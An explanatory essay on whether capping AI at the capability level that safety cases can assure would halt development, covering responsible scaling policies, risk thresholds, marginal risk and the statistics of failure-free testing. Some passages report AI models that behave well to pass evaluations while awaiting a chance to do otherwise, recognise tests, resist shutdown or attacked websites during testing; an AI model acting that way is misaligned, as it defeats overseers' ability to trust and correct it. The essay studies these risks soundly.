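# Would capping AI at the level that can be assured today amount to a halt?

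## Why a cap at the assurable level might stop AI development

A capability cap is a rule that forbids anyone to train or use an AI model above a stated level of capability. In one version, developers may go only as far as existing safety research methods can show a model to be safe enough. The idea dates from at least 2023 and became prominent in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both endorsed requirements of this general kind. Critics reply that the methods can show so little that such a cap would stop development, or even force companies to withdraw models already in use. Some of these critics reject the cap for that reason, while others would welcome the stop.

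A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, such as writing software or finding a security flaw in a bank's computer systems. A single capability "level" is a simplification, because a model may be strong at one task and weak at another. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety for a stated use. One form of assurance is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for one application in one environment. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard.

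The assurable level of AI capability is the highest capability at which existing methods can show a model to be safe enough by a stated standard. The weight limit on a road bridge shows how assurance differs from safety. Engineers set the limit by working out what the girders will bear and checking the bearings for rust. The bridge might well carry twice that load, but nobody has shown that it would, so heavy lorries go another way. If the county loses the drawings and can no longer tell what steel is inside the concrete, the engineers may lower the limit although the bridge hasn't changed. The assurable level of AI capability can likewise change with the evidence, even if the models stay the same.

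The proposal took its present shape in September 2023, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR, which was then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under such a policy, a developer states which capabilities its current protections can handle, tests its models for early signs that they are exceeding that limit, and stops scaling up or deploying until the protections catch up. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought the worry premature, since each group could expect the tests to prove it right. It also foresaw that some capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might need protections so far out of reach that a developer would have to pause indefinitely.

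Three years later, the heads of two leading companies asked for something similar from all developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in a company post on 30 November 2026 that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with a comparable condition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

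### The argument, and where people leave it

The argument that such a cap would stop development runs as follows.

1. No one should build or use a model more capable than existing methods can show to be safe enough.
2. Existing methods can show very little about the safety of highly capable models.
3. So the highest permitted level lies at or below the level of today's best models.
4. So the cap is a halt: no one may build a model more capable than today's best.

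Amodei rejects the conclusion, calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He holds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits of AI are great. Both reasons concern the harm the cap could do, so they count against step 1. He also believes AI can be built safely, which would count against step 2 if he could show it. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise reverses the burden of proof in step 1, because the cap forbids a model until someone shows it is safe, whereas a company following Amodei's promise continues until it loses confidence that AI can be built safely. The law he proposes is closer to the cap, since it would let the government block a model whose safety had not kept up with its capability.

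The worry about rivals is weaker when the cap binds them too. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, illustrates this with invented numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). In his example, two countries are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country gets there first, 60 per cent if the other does, and perhaps 10 per cent if neither rushes. Your country has reason to rush if its rival is sure to. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 points of extinction risk for the sake of a world order you like better, and that can easily be the worse choice. So a country might refuse to obey a cap alone and still want one that both obey. Carlsmith thinks such an agreement is much harder to reach between countries than within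 one, and warns that enforcing it could concentrate power dangerously.

METR had already written an exception for developers facing reckless competitors. A developer that judges the risk from its competitors' scaling unacceptable, and has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, may in some scenarios keep scaling if it tells its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe.

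People who want much more restraint than Amodei does also object to step 1. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a rule that a company must halt development until it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe to deploy. He argues that even if a magic box detected every harmful deployment in advance, a thief could steal the recipe for a model that the company never deployed. The warning might also come too late, as for a driver who doesn't try the brakes until the cliff edge is close.

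Westover is the bluntest voice in the dispute on step 2. He argues that no one knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. This leaves room for a model that is safe because it is weak. AISI made the same distinction in 2024. It held that the models of that time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to rule those risks out. It thought full safety cases were not yet possible for significantly more advanced models. Both camps can cite that judgement, though its first half describes models that are now about two years old. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the companies, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he sees no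 adequate safety case for the systems that Amodei means to build next.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because methods that show little may still show enough for the models now in use. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes each developer as having a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. This picture works with any safety standard, such as a given probability of failure. Carlsmith also allows that people will disagree about where the range ends, and that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default may set no limit at all. A cap at the assurable level is stricter than his picture requires, since it confines developers to the part of the range that they can show to be safe. How much stricter depends on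 the quality of the tests.

Westover doubts that the cap would constrain companies in practice, even if steps 1 to 3 were sound. Auditors would have no settled science to rely on and would face heavy pressure to let work continue, so they would probably accept weak safety cases, and companies would go on as before with the auditors' approval. This is a forecast about how institutions would behave, and he has no record of such audits to draw on. If he is right, a cap that amounts to a halt on paper might not hinder development at all.

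The objection to step 4 is that the assurable level can rise. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls for limits that increase as confidence in safety measures grows. Others accept step 4 and see little harm in it. Grace argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding an excessive stop, and that a society which stopped would be unlikely to leave such a useful technology alone for an extremely long time. Her first claim depends on an estimate of the stakes that many of her opponents do not share. Her second is a guess about politics, and she says she feels she may be missing something.

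### What the cap governs

All this treats "build or use" as one act, when a rule could apply to any of five.

Training a new model comes first, and its longest stage is usually pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company is continuing small-scale research and development in the meantime, so a company can delay one large training run without stopping development.

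The next stage is use inside the company, where staff test a finished model and set it to work, sometimes on the design of its successor. A cap that ignored this stage would miss much of what went wrong in 2026. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that AI models attacked the company Hugging Face and government websites during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. Anthropic is now trying a limit at this stage. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

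Release to customers is the stage people usually have in mind. The company typically runs the model on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. If it publishes the weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, it loses that control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and the company cannot recall the copies. METR gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would need restrictions that reliably stop users from getting such help, and security good enough that no malicious person could steal the weights and bypass the restrictions. Publishing the weights would make that security pointless. A model might therefore be assurable when it runs on the company's computers but not when its weights are public.

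The last case is keeping existing models in service. This involves no new step for the cap to forbid, so someone has to order the models withdrawn. METR's policies covered this too, since they were meant to name the conditions under which continued deployment would be too dangerous.

A rule can also require a halt at one stage based on a review of another. Under the scheme Westover criticizes, auditors examine a deployment, and the company must halt development if they are not convinced.

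### Halt, rollback, pause and slowdown

A halt forbids building any model more capable than today's best, while existing models stay in use. A law that made the best model of December 2026 the ceiling and gave no date or condition for lifting it would be a halt. Carlsmith sees a problem with the bluntest version, an indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development. Such a shutdown can leave no room for the safety research it is meant to give time for, and if that research stops, the assurable level has little chance of rising.

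A rollback goes further and takes models out of use, though it may do so for only one kind of work. Westover suggests a stop-gap ban on AI research and development that uses models made after January 2026. Those models could still answer customers' questions.

A pause is a halt with a stated date or condition for ending it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Companies can also pause on their own. That same month, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, while its rivals remained free to continue. If a cap at the assurable level does bind at today's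 frontier, it is closer to a pause than to a permanent halt, because it lifts once someone can show that a stronger model is safe, though nobody can say when that will happen.

In a slowdown, models go on improving at a lower rate. Amodei (2026) asked for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adding that progress "will still seem fast". It can be hard to tell from an announcement how much a slowdown will delay progress. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. In the same model, the 14-day wait would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic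 kept to it throughout. Lifland's group wants a pause, its estimates carry wide uncertainty, and it thinks its figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. Even so, a delay that sets a company far back against its rivals may hardly change when the dangerous models arrive.

The effect of a cap at the assurable level depends partly on how much risk the regulator accepts. Suppose two regulators agree on every test result, but one accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps cause a disaster and the other accepts only one in a million. The first may leave every current model in service, while the second may have to withdraw several. No experiment can determine how much risk is acceptable. Whether assurance methods can show that a model of a given capability meets either standard is a question of fact.

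## The choices that fix the assurable level

The regulator's risk tolerance is one of several choices that determine the assurable level. The others can be seen in the parts of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means for the system. The argument explains why the evidence gives good reason to think the system meets the objective. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, including who may use the system, for how long and with which safeguards running.

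One illustrative safety case concerns a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective is a less than one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model is too weak to cause such an event, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outsiders who tried to misuse it. The scope leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompts and supporting software. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

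Research can improve the evidence and expose a bad argument, but it cannot set the objective and only partly settles the scope. Changing the objective or the scope changes the assurable level, even if the model and the test results stay the same.

### Which harms count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the company's plan for handling AI capabilities that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework applies in full to a capability only if it meets five conditions: the capability has a plausible path to the harm, tests can track the danger, the harm would be severe, it was out of reach with the tools of 2021, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI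 research. OpenAI listed several others for further study, including nuclear capabilities and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

The condition about tests matters most for a cap. A danger that nobody can measure stays off the main list, so ignorance tends to raise the permitted level. A regulator who wanted evidence on every plausible danger would instead set the level lower when tests were missing. OpenAI reduces the effect a little by asking for some extra safeguards when a model with a dangerous capability in one of the main areas also shows certain abilities on the second list.

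The size of a harm can also determine whether it counts as a hazard. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) ask whether a model pursuing a goal its makers did not intend becomes a hazard only once the likely damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. They point out that a model's habit of flattering users could harm people psychologically and still fall outside definitions built around catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also narrows the scope, seeing company frameworks as most valuable where a new model does more than match existing tools.

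Someone must also decide how to combine the harms that do count. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers judge each risk separately and rarely say how they combine the results. Some established methods let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. Under such a method, a model that makes hospital networks much safer might be accepted even though it gives fraudsters some help. If one unacceptable risk is enough to rule a model out, the safer networks can't offset the fraud risk, and the assurable level is lower.

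### How much risk, and over what period

Older industries have numerical risk limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers expect an operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

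Figures for AI vary far more. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give 0.1 per cent as a sample limit on the chance that a system causes a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, during a set period of use. If that period is a year, the limit is 10,000 times looser than the one in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case, for harm of much the same size. Neither group recommends its number as policy, but Clymer and colleagues recommend stricter limits for worse harms, so a loss of all human control would have a much lower limit than an accident with fifty deaths.

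One limit that AI safety researchers discuss for existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, is 0.25 per cent over the whole life of an AI company. Looser versions allow 1 or 5 per cent. These limits are high compared with aviation's. The argument for them is that roughly 0.7 per cent of people die each year and powerful AI might save some of them, so delay could also lead to deaths. The choice of limit affects how much a developer must do. Suppose all the evidence on a model leaves a 3 per cent chance that it would bring about such a disaster. The model already meets the 5 per cent limit. To meet the 1 per cent limit, its developer needs safeguards that cut the risk to a third, and to meet the 0.25 per cent limit, to a twelfth.

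A lifetime limit, unlike a limit on each model, adds up the risk from everything a company releases. A company that releases three models, each with an independent 0.1 per cent risk, has run a total risk of about 0.3 per cent. It has broken the strictest lifetime limit even though every model passed the sample test of Clymer and colleagues. Under such a limit, a company could have to stop because of its earlier releases, even if its newest model were no more dangerous than its first. Risk also adds up across companies, so ten that each use up a 0.25 per cent allowance together impose a risk of nearly 2.5 per cent. A regulator could avoid that by giving the whole industry a single allowance to divide, much as governments do with pollution permits.

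Developers have mostly avoided naming a probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes limits on estimated harm from limits on a model's capabilities and on the computing power used to train it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that companies did not seem to use limits on estimated harm and instead defined what was too dangerous to release by capability. Ziosi and colleagues found the same two years later. A capability limit is easier to test, but it leaves out who might attack and how well the targets can defend themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's framework scores 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, because it promises to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining the word. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI,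 a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, adds that mature industries face smaller worst cases and that the things they inspect cannot subvert the inspection. AI's larger worst case is a reason to tolerate less risk than aviation does, and the possibility of subversion is a reason to doubt any number the tests produce.

### Which arguments count

A regulator must also decide which kinds of argument it will accept. Clymer and colleagues describe four.

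A developer making an inability argument claims that a model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards off and nobody watching. First, a red team, testers who act as attackers, lists the ways in which users or the model itself might cause the harm. It then designs simpler tasks that a model would have to master before it could carry out any of those plans. The developer trains the model on these tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and the model must still fail. The developer has to show that this training would have revealed the ability if the model had it, and that the model will not acquire it while in use. The developer also has to show that the red team was about as resourceful as real attackers. This is the hardest step, since users keep inventing software that makes models more capable. The developer can argue that such inventions will make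 little difference, or promise to monitor them and test the model again.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could cause the harm but claims that it would not. The developer tests the model in many different circumstances, finds that it consistently behaves in some way that excludes the harm, such as following the developer's rules, and argues that it will keep behaving this way in use. This inference can fail because conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, as when millions of users together try harder to defeat the safeguards than the testers did. It can also fail because some inputs that trigger disastrous behaviour may be so rare that no tester comes across them, though some user eventually will.

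A harder problem is that the model may behave well in order to pass its evaluation, while waiting for an opportunity to do otherwise. Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways a developer could respond. The developer could show that the model would be dangerous only if it were pretending, and then show that it is not pretending. Or the developer could examine the model's internal workings to find out whether it represents its own actions as harmful. In 2024 the researchers thought that both approaches would probably need fundamental research advances before anyone could use them for advanced systems.

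A control argument is that monitoring and restrictions prevent a capable model from doing the harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned at least as much trust as human experts.

If the regulator accepts only inability arguments, the assurable level is the point at which models start to pass the tests for dangerous skills, and better safeguards cannot raise it. Accepting other kinds of argument as well may raise the level, but the case for safety would have weaker support. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but that nobody had well-established methods for the other kinds.

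Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety engineering, object to the way AI researchers use all such arguments. In nuclear power or aerospace, engineers begin the safety case with the first designs and maintain it until they scrap the system. AI researchers, on their account, mostly wait for a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers have found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers took throughout the design, and firing birds into them is only one step in showing that they are safe. A comparable safety case for AI would cover decisions such as what the developer left out of the training data, or whether it chose a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in older industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers abandon those industries'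 methods.

Buhl and colleagues had called for a document that developers keep up to date from design onwards, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion brief. The record in older industries is also weaker than the objection suggests. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also worked on the critique, reports that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. It also cites the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Still, if a regulator adopted the engineers' standard, a cap would affect existing models differently. A developer can run new tests on a finished model but cannot go back and train it differently,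 so some models already in use could fail for lack of records, however well they did in the tests.

### Where the model works

A narrow scope can make up for a good deal of weakness in a safety case's evidence. Habli and colleagues contrast AI built for one purpose, such as recommending treatment for sepsis in intensive care, with a general-purpose model that researchers assess apart from any setting. Doctors and engineers can list the hazards of a single-purpose system and work through them, but for a general-purpose model, Buhl and colleagues say it is virtually impossible to assess every scenario one by one. They expect that developers may have to make safety cases for particular applications and widen the scope as methods improve.

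The same model could therefore be within the assurable level for summarising hospital letters and above it for open use by the public. A cap that applied to each use separately would lead to many partial rollbacks. A cap on training could not vary by use in this way, because a developer usually trains a model before anyone knows all its uses. Restricting a model to a narrow use also provides assurance only to the extent that barriers keep the model within that use.

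### Who must prove what, and to whom

A safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the cap does. Although this makes no difference for models that are clearly feeble or clearly dangerous, it is enough to decide whether to allow the many models that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous.

Whoever writes the rule must also say what happens when the developer cannot meet this burden. OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical. At High, the company may keep developing a model but may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This second restriction is a pause in the sense used earlier, though OpenAI partly controls when it ends. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking after approval and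 to revoke approval if new evidence undermines the case, which would make withdrawing a single model a routine event.

They also want an outside team to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety authorities, including Britain's defence ministry, have considered risk cases and rejected them.

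The assurable level depends as much on who judges the evidence as on the rule they apply. In aviation, a public regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. At OpenAI, under the 2025 framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Buhl and colleagues prefer an independent reviewer between the developer and whoever decides, and note that a regulator sometimes both reviews and decides. Even an independent reviewer has no history of AI catastrophes to count, so the reviewer's estimate depends heavily on prior beliefs. Two honest panels could read the same evidence and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with part of this uncertainty by requiring a safety margin, which companies often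 leave out, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

### Absolute or marginal risk

The figures above are limits on absolute risk, the total chance that a model causes harm. Companies more often look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and tools already pose. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain the attraction in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate the total well, but a comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain. The result depends on the baseline, which might be human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model.

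By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six took competitors' models into account. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy at that time, which it has since rewritten, had a similar clause, on the ground that the added risk would be small.

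An invented example shows how much depends on this choice, even when nobody disputes the findings. Model M is tied for best on the market with a rival's model that has weaker safeguards. M's developer wants to replace it with N, a stronger model that exists as a prototype. Testers find that M fails at a crucial stage in making a biological weapon, even after special training, and that N succeeds, though a novice can get nearly as far with textbooks and M. Experts can show that the yearly chance of M causing an attack that kills 1,000 people is at most 1 in 10,000, and that N would add at most another 1 in 10,000. If the developer withdrew M, most users would switch to the rival's model, so the total risk would fall by at most 1 in 100,000.

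| Standard | M, in use | N, proposed | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: yearly chance of such an attack shown to be below 1 in 10 million | Fails | Fails | Rollback |
| Qualitative: reviewers must judge the risk "low" | Passes | Fails | Halt |
| Marginal: adds no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the risk from what is already available | Passes | Passes | No restriction |

Under the absolute standard, the evidence for M is a thousand times too weak. M may be safe enough, but its developer cannot show it, so M goes out of service. Under the qualitative standard, the reviewers call M's risk low because M fails at the crucial stage. That argument no longer applies to N, and the reviewers have no established method for judging the other arguments, so they refuse N. A more lenient panel might also call N's total risk of at most 1 in 5,000 low, and then there would be no halt. Under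 the marginal standard, both models add little to what people can already do.

The choice of baseline can reverse this last result. If the regulator measures added risk from a year before M or its rival existed, N adds up to 2 in 10,000 and fails, while M just passes, so the marginal standard also produces a halt. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. It measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while the baseline in its clause on rivals changes as the market does.

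A moving baseline lets risk rise step by step. Ten successors to M, each adding 1 in 10,000, could take the yearly chance from 1 to 11 in 10,000, and each would have passed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparison with earlier AI models can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Williams and colleagues add that standards can also collapse all at once if one company's lapse allows the others to relax theirs. They doubt that companies can judge each other's models well enough to apply such a rule, given that Anthropic released its own Claude Opus 4 before it had settled whether the model crossed one of its thresholds. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. These objections are strong against a moving baseline but much weaker against one fixed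 at a date before the dangerous models appeared.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that an absolute standard forbids models whose withdrawal would change little. In the example, withdrawing M deprives its users of a useful tool, lowers the yearly risk by at most 1 in 100,000, and sends people to a product with weaker safeguards. That is a serious consideration for a company deciding alone. Like the worry about losing a race, it matters much less when the rule also binds the rival, because then both models are withdrawn. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls marginal reasoning anti-cooperative for this reason. The post adds that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disputes this arithmetic with an example in which three developers each independently run an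 80 per cent risk. Their combined risk would be 99.2 per cent, and removing one of them would lower it only to 96. But this example supports stopping all three more than it supports leaving any of them alone.

The reply regains its strength where the regulator cannot reach the rival, either because the rival is abroad or because its model's weights are already public. The EU's code appears to make a limited concession of this kind. Williams and colleagues read it as letting a developer set its protections against theft by comparison with models whose weights anyone can download, but it is less clear whether the same comparison can excuse weaker safeguards on what the model does.

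## What failure-free testing can prove

A regulator who has chosen a risk tolerance still needs evidence that a model meets it. The most obvious evidence is a long series of tests that the model passes without failure. Probability theory sets a definite limit on what such a series can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails with some unknown probability p each time someone uses it, and that testers run it n times and see no failure. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean series very unlikely, so statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce the series less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject solves the equation

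(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

After 10,000 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about 3 billion runs without a failure, which is as many as users would make in ten months.

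Clean tests are much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent, and seven of the eight well-known test suites Kaur examined have at least that many prompts. None has the roughly 3,000 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent.

For a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster, it is natural to count each year of use as one run. Supporting Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million with clean runs alone would take 30 million years of use. Clymer and colleagues' sample limit of 0.1 per cent, if it applies to a year, would take 3,000. After a model's first year on the market, n = 1 and the equation gives p = 0.95, so a company whose model has caused no disaster in that year can be 95 per cent confident only that the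 yearly chance is below 95 per cent.

### The same problem in aircraft software

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

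They also asked whether engineers could shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they appeared. Using data from an earlier debugging experiment, they projected that one program would reach the target after its 23rd bug was removed, and that finding this last bug alone would take some 340,000 years. Engineers first find the bugs that cause the most frequent failures, so each later bug takes longer to appear and removing it improves reliability less.

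They allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A program that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could complete the necessary tests in 16 days. AI companies can also test quickly, by running thousands of copies of a model at once, but their customers run thousands of copies at once too. The assurance that testing gives therefore depends on the number of tests relative to the number of uses. This helps a model with a narrow job. One that summarises 100 hospital letters a day handles 36,500 a year, and 10 million clean tests on similar letters would show that it fails at most about once in 90 years.

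Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. If the observer starts with no idea what that rate is, then after any period without failure there is an even chance that the program will run for the same period again before it fails. So an observer who wants even odds that the program will last another billion hours must first watch it run for a billion hours without failure. If there is time to test for only 1,000 hours, the observer can conclude that the program will probably last a million hours only by having more or less believed this at the start.

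Both results still stand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after two decades and found their basic message "still valid". Faster computers had made much longer test runs feasible, but confidence then depended on whether the test equipment and the method for recognising a wrong answer could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it, and the state of knowledge. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore holds that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of risk in AI agents, still cites the 1993 paper for the point that showing a very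 small failure probability takes very many trials.

### Assumptions that general-purpose models break

Even these figures assume that the test runs are independent. Test-writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction for this and finds that, with 25 prompts to a template and a weak correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. A test with no failures then supports an upper bound on the harm rate of about 2 per cent, instead of 0.57 per cent.

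If tests may be correlated, a longer run of failure-free tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows this for a cautious assessor who has little other evidence and cannot rule out correlation. This assessor's confidence can fall because a mediocre program whose tests all resemble one another would also produce a very long failure-free run. Under the starting beliefs in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), however, doubts about independence reduce the assessor's confidence only slightly. An assessor therefore needs to know something about the system before testing starts.

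Second, the tests must resemble use. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. By one measure, the prompts in the collections were over three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary users, and the collections might be much closer to what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public record of real attacks that would settle it. Without some link between tests and use, failure-free tests put no limit on failures in use, since those may all occur in situations the testers never tried.

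An autopilot operates in a fairly stable environment, but a general-purpose model does not. Customers connect it to new tools, and an attacker who finds a prompt that makes it fail can repeat the prompt thousands of times and publish it, so the failure rate can rise even if the model doesn't change. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, and checking for this requires separate experiments.

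Third, testers must notice a failure when it happens. If a model writes a program with a hidden security flaw and the tester approves it, the run counts as failure-free.

Testing of AI models is also rarely failure-free. Testers usually find many failures, fix what they can and carry on. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that puts an upper limit on the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. An ecologist might similarly estimate the chance that the next animal trapped belongs to a new species. The limit remains valid even if testers check it after every run and stop when it is low enough, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical guarantees. The method also extends to tests that differ from real use in a known way and to imperfect automatic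 judges. But testers must still know what real use will look like, and the method counts new kinds of failure without regard to how bad they are, so a low limit doesn't rule out a disaster.

### Getting more from fewer tests

Developers can reply that they never rely on failure-free tests alone. An engineer who understands a design can be confident in it before testing, and the Bayesian calculation includes that confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a careful way to do this. The assessor considers every starting belief that fits the available evidence, updates each one with the test results, and uses the least favourable answer. Used this way, partial knowledge reduces the testing needed without letting the assessor claim more than the evidence supports.

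Such knowledge is hard to find for a large AI model. A developer might point to a good record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for that argument. If a method has worked in all of n past projects, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, but a new frontier model is worth building because it can do things its predecessors could not.

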